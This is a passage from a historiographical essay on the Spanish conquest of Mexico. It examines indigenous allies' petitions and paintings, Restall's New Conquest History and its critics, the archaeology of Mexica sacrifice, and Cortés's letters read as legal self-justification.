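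The painters presented the war as one fought by two equal partners. Tlaxcalan captains wear their own feathered emblems and often carry Spanish swords, and Malinche sometimes fights with a sword and shield. In a battle scene that Fitch reproduces, horses and Spanish dogs join the attack among severed heads and arms. Other scenes show porters carrying anchors, a cannon and even a Spaniard. The enemy warriors are barefoot and plainly dressed, although Díaz and Alvarado described opponents in Guatemala with splendid plumes. Asselbergs thinks the painters wanted to set the Tlaxcalans apart from the peoples they had helped to conquer.

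Tlaxcala fought at least three early battles against Cortés, but none of its paintings shows them. Instead, the lords embrace the Spaniards and offer them gifts. But in an extract that Fitch prints from Cortés's second letter, the Tlaxcalan commander Xicotencatl and about fifty leading men come to Cortés to ask his pardon after trying their utmost to defeat him.

Diego Muñoz Camargo made Tlaxcala's case in a written description of the province. He delivered it to Philip II in person while serving as the official interpreter of a Tlaxcalan embassy to Spain in 1583–85. It formally answered a royal questionnaire, but Wake explains in *Codex Tlaxcala* that its main purpose was to win favours, including relief from tribute. The manuscript includes 156 drawings, 80 of which closely match scenes in the Lienzo.

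In one of the matching scenes, the Lienzo shows a priest blessing the rulers of Tlaxcala with a communion wafer. The later artist replaced the wafer with a small pitcher of holy water, so that the rulers are being baptised during Cortés's first visit. Muñoz Camargo's text also has them baptised then. Neither Cortés nor Díaz mentions this baptism, and Charles Gibson found that the story first appeared late in the sixteenth century. The Tlaxcalans, who had already claimed to be loyal allies from the first day, were now also claiming to have been Christians for almost as long.

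By the 1560s they were pressing the Crown for exemption from tribute. They said that Cortés had promised it to them, along with a share of conquered land and an equal division of the spoils. Spanish records offer little evidence of such a promise, but the Tlaxcalans did obtain a good deal:

- the use of the Habsburg coat of arms, granted in 1535, and the title of Most Noble and Loyal City
- coats of arms for individual nobles, some of whom could also wear Spanish clothes and carry weapons
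- confirmation of their traditional form of government and their market
- limits on the labour they owed in the Spanish city of Puebla and on the tribute they sent to Mexico City

They never secured the complete exemption they wanted. The council kept up its campaign over tribute for almost two centuries.

### Rivals for the credit

The Council of Huejotzingo, an altepetl near Tlaxcala, told the story differently in its *Letter to the King of Spain*, written in Nahuatl in 1560. The council wrote that its people had walked twenty leagues to greet Cortés, had never attacked a Spaniard, and had carried the sick and wounded on their backs. It said they had also supplied wood and pitch for the boats used against the Mexica. It claimed that they alone had gone with the Spaniards on every later campaign, from Michoacan to Guatemala.

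The council told the king that the Tlaxcalans, by contrast, had made war on the Spaniards for fifteen days, although Huejotzingo had advised them not to. It said that they often ran away in battle and that the Spaniards hanged several of their nobles for fighting badly. It also said that they had resisted the friars, whereas Huejotzingo had burned its idols willingly. The council assured him, "In this we do not lie, for the conquerors know it well."

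The council wrote because royal officials had raised the town's tribute from about 2,000 pesos a year to 14,800, plus maize. The appeal failed. The council's claim to have been the only ally on all those campaigns is certainly false, since other towns sent men to several of the same places. But it was right about the early fighting, which Cortés and Díaz also describe. The Tlaxcalan painters left that fighting out, and the council recorded it because of its rivalry with Tlaxcala.

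Other allies also belittled Tlaxcala. Don Francisco de Sandoval Acacitli, a ruler from Chalco, took his warriors north with the viceroy in 1541 and dictated an account of the campaign in Nahuatl. He always describes the men of Chalco as the most formidable and willing, and the Tlaxcalans as among the first to go home.

Texcoco had more to explain, because it had been one of the three partners in the Aztec empire. Fernando de Alva Ixtlilxochitl dealt with this by focusing on his ancestor and namesake, a Texcocan prince who had quarrelled with his brothers over the throne and sided with Cortés. In his "Thirteenth Relation", written about a century after the war, the prince is a brilliant commander and a zealous Christian who even threatens his mother when she refuses baptism. The University of Iowa's article on the English translation, *A new perspective on the conquest of Mexico*, remarks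 that one might have expected a descendant to keep quiet about such a man. A reviewer quoted by the translation's publisher, Penn State University Press, calls the work "ethnopatriotism at its finest" and says that no other Nahua leader took part in so many conquests and lived to tell of them.

### The road to Guatemala

The people of Quauhquechollan, south-west of Tlaxcala, left one of the most detailed pictures of a campaign after 1521. They painted it on a cotton cloth whose right-hand side has since been cut off; what remains measures 2.35 by 3.25 metres. Scholars long supposed that this Lienzo de Quauhquechollan showed events in Mexico. According to Universidad Francisco Marroquín's *How do we know what the Lienzo de Quauhquechollan says?*, Asselbergs worked out in 2001–2002 that it showed the conquest of Guatemala.

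The story begins with the lords of Quauhquechollan meeting the Spaniards in 1520. In the opening scene, a Habsburg eagle holds a Spanish sword in one claw and an indigenous one in the other. A road marked with footprints and hoofprints leads to Guatemala. From 1527, men from the town fought there under Jorge de Alvarado, Pedro's brother, against the Kaqchikels and other Maya peoples. The painters gave the Spaniards and their own warriors the same white skin, and made their enemies brown or red. They also showed the campaign's brutality, including dogs tearing people apart.

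Asselbergs found that the cloth has nearly the same layout as a map from Cuauhtinchan, another Nahua altepetl. The map shows how the founders left their place of origin and fought their way to a new home. In such stories a god or a great ancestor leads the migration, and on the cloth Jorge de Alvarado has that role. To the painters, the campaign in Guatemala was another conquest and settlement of the kind their histories celebrated. Some of the men settled there, in their own district of the new Spanish capital.

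Spanish writers recorded little about Jorge's campaign, so the cloth is one of the main sources for it. Mundy (2009), reviewing Asselbergs's book on the subject, says that the indigenous troops heavily outnumbered their Spanish leaders and that in many ways the conquest was theirs. But she notes that the men of Quauhquechollan had no choice about going, since Jorge held their town in encomienda. They probably also hoped for a share of the spoils.

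### Who was using whom

Michel Oudijk and Matthew Restall argue for indigenous initiative in their chapter of Matthew and Oudijk's book. Their case is strongest for the start of the war, when Cortés knew least about the country. Gómara wrote that the ruler of Cempoala, a town near the Gulf coast, proposed a league with Tlaxcala, Huejotzingo and others to attack Tenochtitlan. Díaz flatly denied this, saying that Cortés had started the revolt by pressing the Cempoalans to seize Moctezuma's tribute collectors.

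Díaz, unlike Gómara, was there. But Gómara's hero was Cortés, and he had no obvious reason to credit anyone else with the plan, unless he thought an invitation from an oppressed people made the war look more just. These two accounts are not enough to settle the dispute.

Díaz gives better evidence that the Cempoalans were using Cortés in the episode that follows his story about the old musketeer Heredia. A Mexica garrison was supposedly in the town of Tizapancingo, and the ruler of Cempoala sent two thousand men with Cortés to drive it out. When they arrived, the Spaniards discovered that the ruler had brought them there to settle an old quarrel with his neighbours. Díaz usually portrays Cortés as tricking others, so he is unlikely to have invented a story in which Cortés was fooled.

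The Cempoalans also chose the route inland. A local ruler subject to Moctezuma advised Cortés to go through Cholula, but the Cempoalans insisted on Tlaxcala, the old enemy of the Mexica, and Cortés took their advice. He could not have judged for himself which towns would fight him and which might join him.

The Tlaxcalans did not invite the Spaniards, and Oudijk and Restall suspect that they could eventually have defeated them if they had kept fighting, as some Tlaxcalans wished. By making peace they gained a partner against the Mexica, and they could go back to fighting alone if the partnership failed. Their lords gave daughters to the Spanish captains, as Nahua rulers did when they wanted a lasting alliance. One daughter, baptised Luisa, went with Pedro de Alvarado on nearly all his campaigns, and her sister Lucía was given to his brother Jorge. No one recorded what the two women wanted,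 but the Tlaxcalan troops respected them, which helped keep the troops loyal to the brothers.

In central Mexican histories, a victorious lord divides conquered territory among the captains who fought for him. The rulers of Cholula, for example, had once rewarded foreign warriors with noble titles, land and people to work it. Oudijk and Restall argue that the allies expected the same custom to apply after 1521, and turned to petitions when the Spaniards kept most of the rewards.

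This explains what rulers wanted much better than why ordinary men went. A lord might ally with the Spaniards because he thought them useful, but a porter carrying an anchor across the mountains had no part in that decision. Schroeder notes that some men travelled in chains, and that many of those who fought in Guatemala came from towns the Alvarados held in encomienda.

Restall now objects to the phrase "native allies". In 2007 he and Oudijk had tried calling the whole force, Spaniards included, "the allies". Dyck reports that Restall went further in a 2021 afterword to his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, where he called "native allies" Hispanocentric because local leaders often initiated the alliances with Spaniards. His objection fits Cempoala in 1519 very well, but it fits Quauhquechollan in 1527 much less well, because by then Jorge de Alvarado could order its people to march.

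### How far to believe them

Most of the written claims come from petitions, which deserve the same suspicion as the files that Spanish soldiers submitted to seek rewards. The towns wanted lower taxes, land or rank, and many wrote after most of the fighters had died. They had also learned from Spanish practice what kind of service the Crown rewarded, so they had good reason to say that their ancestors had joined willingly and fought everywhere.

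A petition from Tepexi, in what is now the state of Puebla, shows how hard it can be to decide whether such claims are true. In 1584 its ruler, don Joachin de San Francisco, asked for relief from tribute because of what his grandfather Matzatzin had done. He said that Cortés had made Matzatzin a captain in 1520, and that Matzatzin had then conquered as many as twenty towns to the south before Tenochtitlan fell. Neither Cortés nor Díaz mentions any of this, but some thirty witnesses supported don Joachin, and he won his exemption in 1588.

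Oudijk and Restall are inclined to believe him. They suggest that Cortés kept quiet about Matzatzin because Matzatzin had given him gold and he did not want to pay the king's fifth on it. They also point out that many of the witnesses came from the conquered towns, and that the Lienzo de Tlaxcala places Tepexi at the same point in the war. But the Lienzo includes Tepexi among the conquests, which is odd if its ruler was a willing ally, and the witnesses spoke more than sixty years after the events.

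Cortés provides some support for the claim that Matzatzin took Coixtlahuaca, among other places. He reported that envoys from Coixtlahuaca and eight other towns in that region came to submit to him in 1520. The towns gave in without a Spanish campaign. Matzatzin may have persuaded them, but they may also have made their own decision.

Some of the evidence is much firmer. In his first letter to Cortés from Guatemala, Pedro de Alvarado did not mention his indigenous troops. In the second, he gave his strength as 250 Spaniards and added, in parentheses, "about five or six thousand friendly Indians". He was writing during the campaign and gained nothing by admitting it. Díaz, who wanted recognition for the ordinary Spanish soldier, admitted how pleased he and his companions were when Cempoala gave them four hundred porters, because until then they had carried their own bags.

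Spaniards also testified for the allies under oath. Pedro Gonzáles Nájera, who had fought in Guatemala, said in 1573 that Tlaxcalans, Mexica, Cholulans, Zapotecs and others had been in all the battles there. Another witness in the Guatemalan allies' case said that their guides always went ahead, and that the Spaniards would otherwise have died many times in ambushes and hidden pits. These witnesses were not neutral, because the petitioners had chosen them, but a Spanish conqueror who praised Indian troops was giving up some of the credit for himself.

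Besides the petitions, place names in Guatemala are evidence of the allies' role. The Nahua troops translated Maya place names into Nahuatl or made up new ones, and the Spaniards learned the names from them. The K'iche' Maya town of Xe Lajuj Noj became Quetzaltenango, perhaps after the quetzal feathers its lords wore into battle. Many of these names are still in use.

The paintings are harder to dismiss as tax appeals. Asselbergs thinks the people of Tlaxcala and Quauhquechollan first made such cloths for themselves, to hang up or spread out while a speaker told the story, and only later showed them to Spanish officials. The Lienzo de Quauhquechollan supports this, because someone added its alphabetic labels after the painters had finished, in spaces not meant for them. A town could still exaggerate its own part at home, but it would have found it harder to invent a whole campaign in front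 of the families of the men who had gone on it.

### What they won

If the allies' aim was to bring down Tenochtitlan, they succeeded. The Mexica stopped collecting tribute from their neighbours, and Tlaxcala no longer had to defend itself against them. The German historian Stefan Rinke, whose recent history of the war Dyck reviews, thinks life improved for some Nahuatl-speaking peoples, at least for a while. He prefers to call the war the conquest of Tenochtitlan, the climax of a larger Mesoamerican conflict.

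The allies lost many men, and the losses continued long after 1521. Witnesses described an expedition to San Salvador of 300 indigenous soldiers, of whom 140 came back about a hundred days later. The authorities of Xochimilco told the king that more than 1,100 of their men had left on distant campaigns and that none had returned, although some may have settled abroad.

The demands on Huejotzingo began well before the tribute increase of 1560. By 1531 its people, Cortés's allies ten years earlier, were in a legal case against colonial officials, according to the Library of Congress page *Huexotzinco Codex, 1531*. LibreTexts' *The Codex Huexotzinco* describes a painted sheet from the case that records what the town had supplied to Nuño de Guzmán for his conquests, including feathers, gold disks, sandals and people. The town made this record within a few years of the events, so it is better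 evidence than the letter of 1560.

The veterans who stayed in Guatemala did somewhat better. Spaniards called them *indios mexicanos*, and they had privileges that the local Maya lacked, but they never had the same standing as Spaniards. In 1564 their descendants were petitioning for exemption from tribute, and by 1571 indigenous groups in Guatemala were claiming land and a share of tribute, arguing that their ancestors had helped conquer the country. Under the old custom, the victors would have received both soon after the war.

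Tlaxcala kept its own government, but Spaniards settled on its land, and its lawsuits to remove them seldom succeeded. Conditions there had become much worse by the end of the century. In 1591, at the viceroy's request, about 1,500 Tlaxcalans went north to live among peoples the Spaniards had failed to subdue by force. The Crown offered them noble status, freedom from tribute and labour service, food for two years and the right to ride horses. Two of Tlaxcala's rulers refused to take part and went to court over it. Enemies killed sixty of the colonists soon after they arrived.

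Tlaxcalans were still serving the king abroad in 1630, when their council complained to him about Spanish officers who mistreated men recruited for Havana and the Philippines. The council did not ask him to stop sending men there.

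## The New Conquest History and its critics

General histories of the conquest gave little weight to the allies' petitions and paintings until the 1990s, when a group of mostly English-speaking scholars began using them as central evidence. Restall calls the movement the New Conquest History. Its boldest claim is that the war was largely a struggle among indigenous peoples, who supplied most of the fighters on the winning side and often decided where the Spaniards went and whom they attacked. According to the abstract of Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, native people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played "an important but secondary role". On this view, the story of a few Spaniards defeating a much larger native force lasted because historians kept repeating what conquistadors had written to obtain rewards.

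### What New Philology supplied

The movement grew out of earlier work on life under Spanish rule. In *The Aztecs under Spanish Rule* (1964), Gibson used records that indigenous communities produced for colonial officials, and found that local lords kept their importance much longer than the idea of a crushing defeat would suggest. Kalil and Fernandes point out that the words "catastrophe" and "trauma" do not appear in his book. Most of his documents were in Spanish or in a form that Spanish officials required. From the 1970s, Lockhart and his students turned to texts that Nahuas wrote in their own language for town business, including council minutes, land sales, lawsuits and thousands of wills. Historians call this work New Philology.

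Restall's *A History of the New Philology and the New Philology in History* (2003) dates the New Philology's pioneering phase to 1976–92. Between 1992 and 1998, its scholars extended the approach to southern Mesoamerica and to documents in Mayan. Restall, who studied under Lockhart, became known for his research on the Maya of Yucatan.

Wills and land sales had already led Lockhart to doubt Book Twelve's portrayal of the Nahuas as awestruck. Although such records contain nothing about who won a battle in 1521, historians who knew these documents went back to the conquest with different questions.

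In a 2012 survey, which Kalil and Fernandes summarise, Restall listed five habits of the New Conquest History. Its historians reread familiar sources, look for unpublished ones, draw attention to neglected people, question catch-all terms such as "Indian", and work across the usual boundaries between regions and disciplines. Rereading familiar sources has probably had the largest effect. Jopp, in *Debunking Columbus*, a 2007 review of *Seven Myths*, explains how Restall traces the heroic story to the probanza, in which a conquistador asked for a reward. Such a man had reason to exaggerate his own part, credit God's help, leave out the Africans who had fought beside him, and describe the conquest as finished.

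### Restall's seven myths

Dyck says Restall wrote *Seven Myths* (2003) to answer misconceptions he kept encountering in his lecture halls. Each chapter addresses one of them.

Restall first disputes the belief that a few exceptional men discovered and conquered America. He argues that Columbus had no unique plan or experience, since the Portuguese had been exploring the Atlantic long before him, and that some other navigator would have reached America within a decade. In *When Montezuma Met Cortés* (2018) he treats Cortés as a mediocrity, a follower during the conquest of Cuba who later failed in Honduras and California. The later failures are weak evidence of mediocrity, because a man can lead one expedition well and the next one badly. Stefan Rinke, who is more moderate, credits Cortés with charisma and a talent for organising, but considers him typical of the minor gentry who went to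 the Indies to make their fortunes.

Restall prefers to call the conquistadors "armed entrepreneurs", since the popular picture of them as soldiers in the king's army is also wrong. Lockhart noticed that they tended to avoid calling themselves "soldiers". Financial History quotes him as saying that the word implied a man on a salary, who depended directly on someone else and had "little claim to direct rewards".

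Besides the indigenous armies, the conquistadors included Africans, both enslaved and free. *Black Conquistadors* (2015) opens with a petition to the Crown by Juan Garrido, a black resident of Mexico City. He said that he had been present at all the invasions with Cortés, at his own expense, and had received neither a salary nor a grant of native labour. He may have exaggerated, but his petition is good evidence that a black man could expect officials to take such a claim seriously.

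The myth of completion is the idea that the conquest was over once the capitals had fallen. Restall points to long resistance in outlying regions and to early failures such as Francisco de Montejo's first attempts to take Yucatan. Even in places that Spaniards thought they controlled, people often still believed they owed loyalty to their own local rulers. Restall borrows Lockhart's term for this, "Double Mistaken Identity", and says the two sides "were both correct and both mistaken", as quoted in SuperSummary's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*.

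Restall's fifth chapter is about communication. Conquistadors wrote as if they and the people they met had understood each other, and seldom mentioned the slow work of interpreters. Later writers such as Todorov made the opposite mistake and blamed the defeat on native people's failure to communicate. Spanish legal procedure shows how little understanding there could be. Before attacking, the Spaniards read a demand for submission, the *requerimiento*, three times to people who did not know its language, as Martínez Baracs notes in *El gran encuentro* (2019).

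Restall accepts that the population collapsed, but rejects the belief that native societies fell apart as well. Jopp supports Restall by citing Terraciano's research on the Mixtecs of Oaxaca, which is based largely on Mixtec-language documents. It shows that the Mixtecs' language, customs and forms of social organisation survived centuries of colonial rule.

The last myth is Spanish superiority. Restall instead attributes the conquest to disease, native disunity and Spanish steel, and he thinks the expeditions would very probably have failed if any one of the three had been missing. *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (Far Outliers, 2012) reprints a passage in which he dismisses guns. Damp air spoiled the powder, and a man with a firearm was lucky to get off one shot before using it as a club. A steel sword was longer and less brittle than the obsidian weapons of Mesoamerica,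 and a Spaniard with one could fight for hours and come away with light wounds. But failed Spanish expeditions outnumbered successful ones, and in Restall's view the sword kept men alive long enough for native allies to save them.

Restall therefore does not deny that the Spaniards had better weapons, though some summaries of his book suggest he does. Like Townsend, he rejects the claim that better weapons meant a better civilisation. He may still undervalue the horse. The art historian Samuel Edgerton made this objection in *Heroics of social climbing cowboys* (Times Higher Education, 2004), comparing a mounted lancer to a T34 tank. The cavalry victories on the road to Cuzco support this objection. But Edgerton goes too far when he says that native peoples had no effective defence, since the Mexica made longer spears against riders.

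### Later work in the same line

David Carballo's *Collision of Worlds* (2020) added archaeology to a debate that had mostly been about texts. Dyck reports that Carballo draws on tests of Tlaxcalan weapons and on digs along the conquistadors' route. At Ixtacamaxtitlan, the remains of buildings contradict Bernal Díaz's account of skull racks and military equipment there. The remains are an independent check on Díaz, unlike a chronicle whose author had read him.

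In *Conquistadors and Aztecs* (2023), Rinke broadened the history of the war for Tenochtitlan to include Spanish women, enslaved Africans and Taínos (native people from the Caribbean) who fought, spied, scouted, dug canals and cooked. He also tells readers when he thinks an event cannot be explained, even by comparing several versions of it. Dyck values this because many histories of the conquest do little more than rework Cortés's letters.

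W. George Lovell, Christopher Lutz and Wendy Kramer found two volumes of Spanish town council records for their book on Guatemala, *Strike Fear in the Land* (2020). Scholars had long believed the volumes lost, but they are now in the Hispanic Society of America in New York. The records show that the Kaqchikel ruler Cahí Ymox led a second uprising against the Spaniards between 1533 and 1535. Jorge de Alvarado brought more of Guatemala under Spanish control than his brother Pedro, whom older books credit with the conquest. Pedro spent only about six and a half years there between 1523 and 1541.

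### Did anyone still believe the myths?

Edgerton accused Restall of setting up "straw men". He wrote that earlier revisionists had already dealt with many of the myths, especially around 1992, the five-hundredth anniversary of Columbus's voyage, and that few readers would still admit to thinking native people inferior.

For specialists he was largely right. Kalil and Fernandes, who are sympathetic to the movement, also find its main ideas in earlier work by Lockhart and Clendinnen. But Restall was also writing for the public, and the Publishers Weekly review of his book describes the triumph of superior European technology and organisation as the "historical consensus". Diamond's bestseller had come out only six years earlier. Edgerton's own review defended one of the myths. He objected to treating Columbus and the conquistadors as ordinary adventurers who got lucky, and asked whether any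 number of other artists could have painted the Sistine Chapel if Michelangelo had not. The comparison doesn't work, because another painter would have produced a different ceiling, while the islands Columbus reached were already there for another navigator to find.

Martínez Baracs, a historian of colonial Tlaxcala, makes the same complaint about Restall's 2018 book more strongly. She admires its research but says that he refutes "phantoms" by setting colonial chronicles against his own discoveries and skipping most of the Spanish-language scholarship in between. He does not mention León-Portilla's *Visión de los vencidos* or the Mexican historian Silvio Zavala's 1968 study of Indian slavery. She adds that even Prescott wrote in 1843 that Indians had, in a sense, conquered the Indian empire.

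Her point about credit is fair, and it matters because the movement's historians present their work as a break with the past. The line from Prescott is less damaging to that claim, because he knew about the allies and still made Cortés the hero, which left later historians something to correct.

### Violence and who gained from it

Some critics think that stressing indigenous initiative makes the conquest sound too much like a partnership. The historian Steve Stern saw this risk in 1992, before the movement had a name. He warned that describing the conquest as a meeting of cultures could obscure the role of power, and that describing it only as destruction could obscure what native people did for themselves.

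Martínez Baracs doubts that "conquistador" is the right word for the men taken to Guatemala, whom Laura Matthew describes in *Memories of Conquest* (2012), since many of them were not free to refuse. She also thinks Restall implies that towns whose native governments survived had won a partial victory, when in her view all of them eventually had to accept Spanish domination. She quotes the *Annals of Juan Bautista*, which indigenous writers in Mexico City kept in Nahuatl in the sixteenth century, where someone asks, "Are we not conquered?" Stephanie Wood found that Nahuas rarely described themselves as conquered, so the line is an exception. A single remark cannot settle what most people thought, but the survival of a town council is also weak evidence of success. Huejotzingo's council, for example, pleaded in 1560 against a sevenfold increase in tribute.

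The charge of playing down violence does not fit Restall's later work. According to Martínez Baracs, Restall's 2018 book describes many more massacres than those usually blamed on Cortés. At Tepeaca, east of Tenochtitlan, the Spaniards killed at least four hundred men and enslaved three thousand women and children, although the people had submitted peacefully. Restall also uses an inventory of Cortés's property to identify 193 indigenous slaves in the household when Cortés died. From their ages and origins, he concludes that raiders had taken many of them as children or teenagers from towns near Mexico City.

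In his review of Restall's *When Montezuma Met Cortés*, Cañizares-Esguerra criticises Restall from the opposite direction. He agrees that this was a war of mass civilian suffering, but asks why Restall portrays only the Spaniards as cruel. Tlaxcalan and Texcocan lords also led massacres, he writes, traded women and expanded an existing system of slavery. If these lords were making their own decisions, as Restall insists, they were responsible for some of the killing too. It is fair to ask for this consistency, and doing so does not imply that the Spaniards were less violent.

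### Uneven scepticism

Restall treats Cortés's letters as self-promotion, yet he and Oudijk were inclined to believe the Tepexi petition, which was just as self-interested. Restall also suggests that Moctezuma drew the Spaniards into his capital partly to add them to his collections of animals and unusual people. Martínez Baracs calls this theory inventive. It deserves at least as much doubt as Cortés's version. Kalil and Fernandes point out that some of the new histories keep the old two sides and merely reverse their roles, replacing gullible Indians with easily manipulated Spaniards.

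Other scholars in the movement have been more even-handed. Lovell, Lutz and Kramer questioned the story of Tecún Umán, a Guatemalan national hero and K'iche' lord whom Pedro de Alvarado supposedly killed in battle in 1524. They pointed out that no K'iche' text from the time mentions him, and that Spaniards did not record his name until the late seventeenth century.

Restall has also criticised his own work. He left the text of *Seven Myths* unchanged in the 2021 edition because he did not want to "disguise" his "original thinking", and put his second thoughts in an afterword. There he says he was not sceptical enough about Díaz's description of the Valley of Mexico or Sahagún's work on Nahua culture. Besides rejecting the phrase "native allies", he regrets having called Malinche an "involuntary mistress" and thinks he should have written "teenage sex slave". He now wants histories that do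 not centre on Columbus, Cortés and Pizarro. None of this withdraws a main argument of the book, and his admission about the sources extends the scepticism he already showed in it.

### How many people did the Mexica sacrifice?

The dispute over human sacrifice is a good test of the movement's scepticism, because archaeologists can check some of what the chroniclers wrote. Spanish authors had a reason to exaggerate the extent of sacrifice, since it helped justify the invasion and the destruction of Nahua religion. Martínez Baracs observes that historians sympathetic to native peoples have had their own reasons to play sacrifice down.

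Restall argues that the usual numbers of sacrifice victims are arithmetically implausible and don't fit the size of the population or the finds at the Templo Mayor, Tenochtitlan's main temple. Durán, for instance, wrote that the Mexica sacrificed 80,400 captives in four days when they dedicated the enlarged temple in 1487, which would be about fourteen people a minute, day and night.

In 2015 archaeologists from Mexico's National Institute of Anthropology and History began uncovering a skull rack, or *tzompantli*, behind Mexico City's cathedral. Martínez Baracs dates it to 1486–1502 and says it measured about 35 metres by 12. Next to it was a round tower of skulls set in mortar, nearly five metres across at its widest, and the archaeologists think a second tower stood on the other side. They concluded that the three structures together held several thousand skulls at a time.

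After this find, nobody can reasonably argue that the Spaniards invented the skull racks or that sacrifice in Tenochtitlan was rare. It also suggests that Tapia's account of the conquest was right about the two towers of skulls and mortar beside the rack. Tapia claimed that he and a companion had calculated that the rack alone held 136,000 heads. That is far above the archaeologists' estimate, although they studied an earlier stage of the structure than the one he saw.

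Nobody knows how long each skull stayed on display, so the excavation cannot establish how many people the Mexica killed each year. If five thousand skulls built up over the whole sixteen years, the Mexica added about three hundred a year. If priests regularly took skulls down and put up new ones, the true figure could be many times higher. Durán's figure of 80,400 is as implausible as it was before the dig, but Restall's doubts about such totals no longer justify distrusting everything the conquistadors wrote about the racks.

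## Did Moctezuma surrender? Cortés's letters as a legal defence

Archaeology can't confirm what Moctezuma said, so historians of his reported surrender depend above all on Cortés's second letter to Charles V. The surrender is the first point on which the main views of the conquest contradict each other. In the traditional story, Moctezuma gave his empire away, which helps explain how a few hundred men could take it. Restall thinks the surrender never happened. Whether or not it did, Cortés had a pressing reason to report one, because when he wrote, the king had not yet decided whether to treat him as a conqueror or a rebel.

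### Orders to trade, not to settle

Cortés left Cuba with permission to explore and trade, but not to found a settlement. Elliott (1986), in *Cortés, Velázquez and Charles V*, explains that Velázquez could not give Cortés the right to settle because he did not yet have it himself. Velázquez was only the deputy of Diego Colón, Columbus's heir, and was still waiting for the Crown to let him conquer and settle on his own account. In his instructions of 23 October 1518, he therefore told Cortés to look for Grijalva's fleet and for Christian captives in Yucatán.

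Three weeks later the Crown made Velázquez *adelantado* of Yucatán, a title that carried the right to conquer and settle. Elliott thinks Cortés had hurried to leave Cuba before this news arrived. It reached him on the Mexican coast on 1 July 1519. Until the king said otherwise, Cortés was "technically a traitor", and Velázquez could have him arrested. Velázquez also had a powerful friend at court, Bishop Juan Rodríguez de Fonseca, who ran the affairs of the Indies and whose niece Velázquez had married.

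### The founding of Vera Cruz

Cortés had prepared one defence before he sailed. He got Velázquez to include a clause in the instructions, the twenty-seventh, that let Cortés handle unforeseen emergencies in whatever way best served God and the Crown. The clause might excuse an unauthorised act, but it still left him under Velázquez's command.

Cortés turned to the *Siete Partidas* to escape that command. He knew this thirteenth-century Castilian law code from his work as a notary. It describes a king and his subjects as partners in protecting the common good against private interests, and says that the laws can be set aside only if all the good men of the land demand it. Cortés presented his own soldiers as the good men of the land in Mexico. He argued that Velázquez wanted only to trade, which would enrich himself, while the soldiers wanted to conquer and settle, which would benefit the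 whole realm.

Valero Silva (1965), in *Veracruz y la legitimidad*, follows the version that the town council later sent to Spain. In that version, the soldiers met behind Cortés's back and called on him to stop trading and found a town. He took a day to consider, agreed, and named the magistrates and councillors of Vera Cruz himself. The next day the council he had just named asked to see his instructions, decided that his powers had expired, and appointed him chief justice and captain in the king's name.

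Cortés had probably arranged most of this, but the soldiers also had their own motives. Valero Silva notes that before the fleet sailed, Velázquez had let people announce that the expedition would settle. Men who had brought their own weapons in the hope of land had good reason to object to going home with only a share of the bartered goods.

Valero Silva overstates the strength of the scheme in arguing that the king could dismiss Cortés afterwards only by first accepting that a lawful Spanish town had appointed him. Fonseca wanted the king to declare Cortés a rebel, and the court took three years to decide.

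### The letter of July 1519 and the ships

The council wrote to Queen Juana and her son Charles in July 1519. Modern editions print this letter in place of Cortés's own first letter, which nobody has found. Gómez-Aguado de Alba (2021), in *Hernán Cortés y su relación epistolar con Carlos V*, points out that the council's letter refers to Cortés in the third person and that he first writes as "I" in the second letter. Elliott nevertheless thinks Cortés dictated most of the council's letter, and calls it "a brilliant piece of special pleading".

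The council described Velázquez as a greedy man who had put little money into the expedition. It did not mention that Grijalva had already taken possession of part of the coast for Velázquez. It begged the monarchs to grant him nothing and to revoke anything they had granted, without acknowledging that people in Vera Cruz already knew his commission had arrived. Two envoys, Francisco de Montejo and Alonso Hernández de Puertocarrero, carried the letter to Spain with the king's fifth and all the treasure that Moctezuma had sent.

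Cortés later said he had also sent a report of his own. Elliott and Valero Silva both doubt it. He would have had to explain his break with Velázquez and the extra fifth of the plunder that his men had promised him, which the council did not mention. Their suspicion is reasonable, but the report may simply have been lost.

The same legal danger helps explain why Cortés disabled his ships. He ran them aground, although in the popular version he burned them so that his men would have to conquer or die. Elliott, in *The Mental World of Hernan Cortes*, suggests that the writer Francisco Cervantes de Salazar may have started the story of the fire in 1546, in a dedication comparing Cortés with the heroes of antiquity. In his later chronicle, Cervantes de Salazar went back to saying that Cortés had beached the ships.

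Cortés got rid of his ships after discovering that some of Velázquez's supporters planned to warn Cuba about the two envoys. He executed two of the plotters. With the ships gone, nobody else could take a message to Velázquez, and the sailors could join the army. Elliott thinks preventing messages was probably the main reason. But Velázquez found out anyway, because Montejo stopped at his own estate in Cuba and showed the treasure to his steward, who told the governor. Velázquez then sent an army under Narváez to deal with Cortés.

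The envoys caught up with Charles in March 1520. He refused to declare Cortés a rebel but put off approving what Cortés had done, and in May he sailed for Germany.

### What Moctezuma says in the second letter

Cortés dated his second letter 30 October 1520, four months after the Mexica had driven him out of Tenochtitlan. He still had no decision from Spain. He had heard that Charles was now Holy Roman Emperor, and he had to tell him that he had won a second empire and lost it. He began by assuring Charles that he had as good a title to be emperor of that land as of Germany.

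Pastrana Flores (2020), in *La entrega del poder de Motecuhzoma*, traces the same idea through three scenes in the letter. On the day the Spaniards arrive, Moctezuma says that his people came from elsewhere under a great lord, who then went home. They have always expected his descendants to return and rule them, and they believe the king who sent Cortés is their "natural lord". Early in 1520 he repeats this to the assembled rulers of the Aztec alliance and tells them to obey Charles, with Cortés as his deputy. Later, when Cortés tries to remove the images from the main temple, the Mexica answer that they left their homeland long ago and may have forgotten the true religion, which Cortés would know better.

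Cortés says that a notary recorded the handover of power before many Spanish witnesses. He later says that he lost all his agreements with the people of the country on the night he fled the city. The loss is believable, since hundreds of Spaniards died that night, but Valero Silva suspects that Cortés sometimes found it convenient to "lose" papers with legal faults.

If Moctezuma had freely become Charles's vassal, the Mexica who rose in 1520 were rebels rather than people defending their city, and Cortés could lawfully make war on them. In his foreword to Huber and Schwaller's volume, Terraciano says that most Spanish narratives treat the uprising as treason that made a "just war" necessary. Elliott adds that the transfer helped Cortés against his Spanish rivals, because an empire that had passed directly to Charles lay outside the jurisdiction of Velázquez and Diego Colón. Cortés could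 then present the loss of the city as a temporary setback, which he blamed on Narváez's arrival.

### A prisoner "in the full possession of his liberty"

Cortés writes that six days after entering Tenochtitlan he decided to take Moctezuma into the Spaniards' quarters. In the English extract printed in Fitch (2004), *Cortés Decides to Imprison Moctezuma*, Cortés says one reason was that Moctezuma might change his mind about serving the king, since the Spaniards were "somewhat troublesome and difficult to please". If Moctezuma had willingly given up his empire, Cortés should not have needed to guard him.

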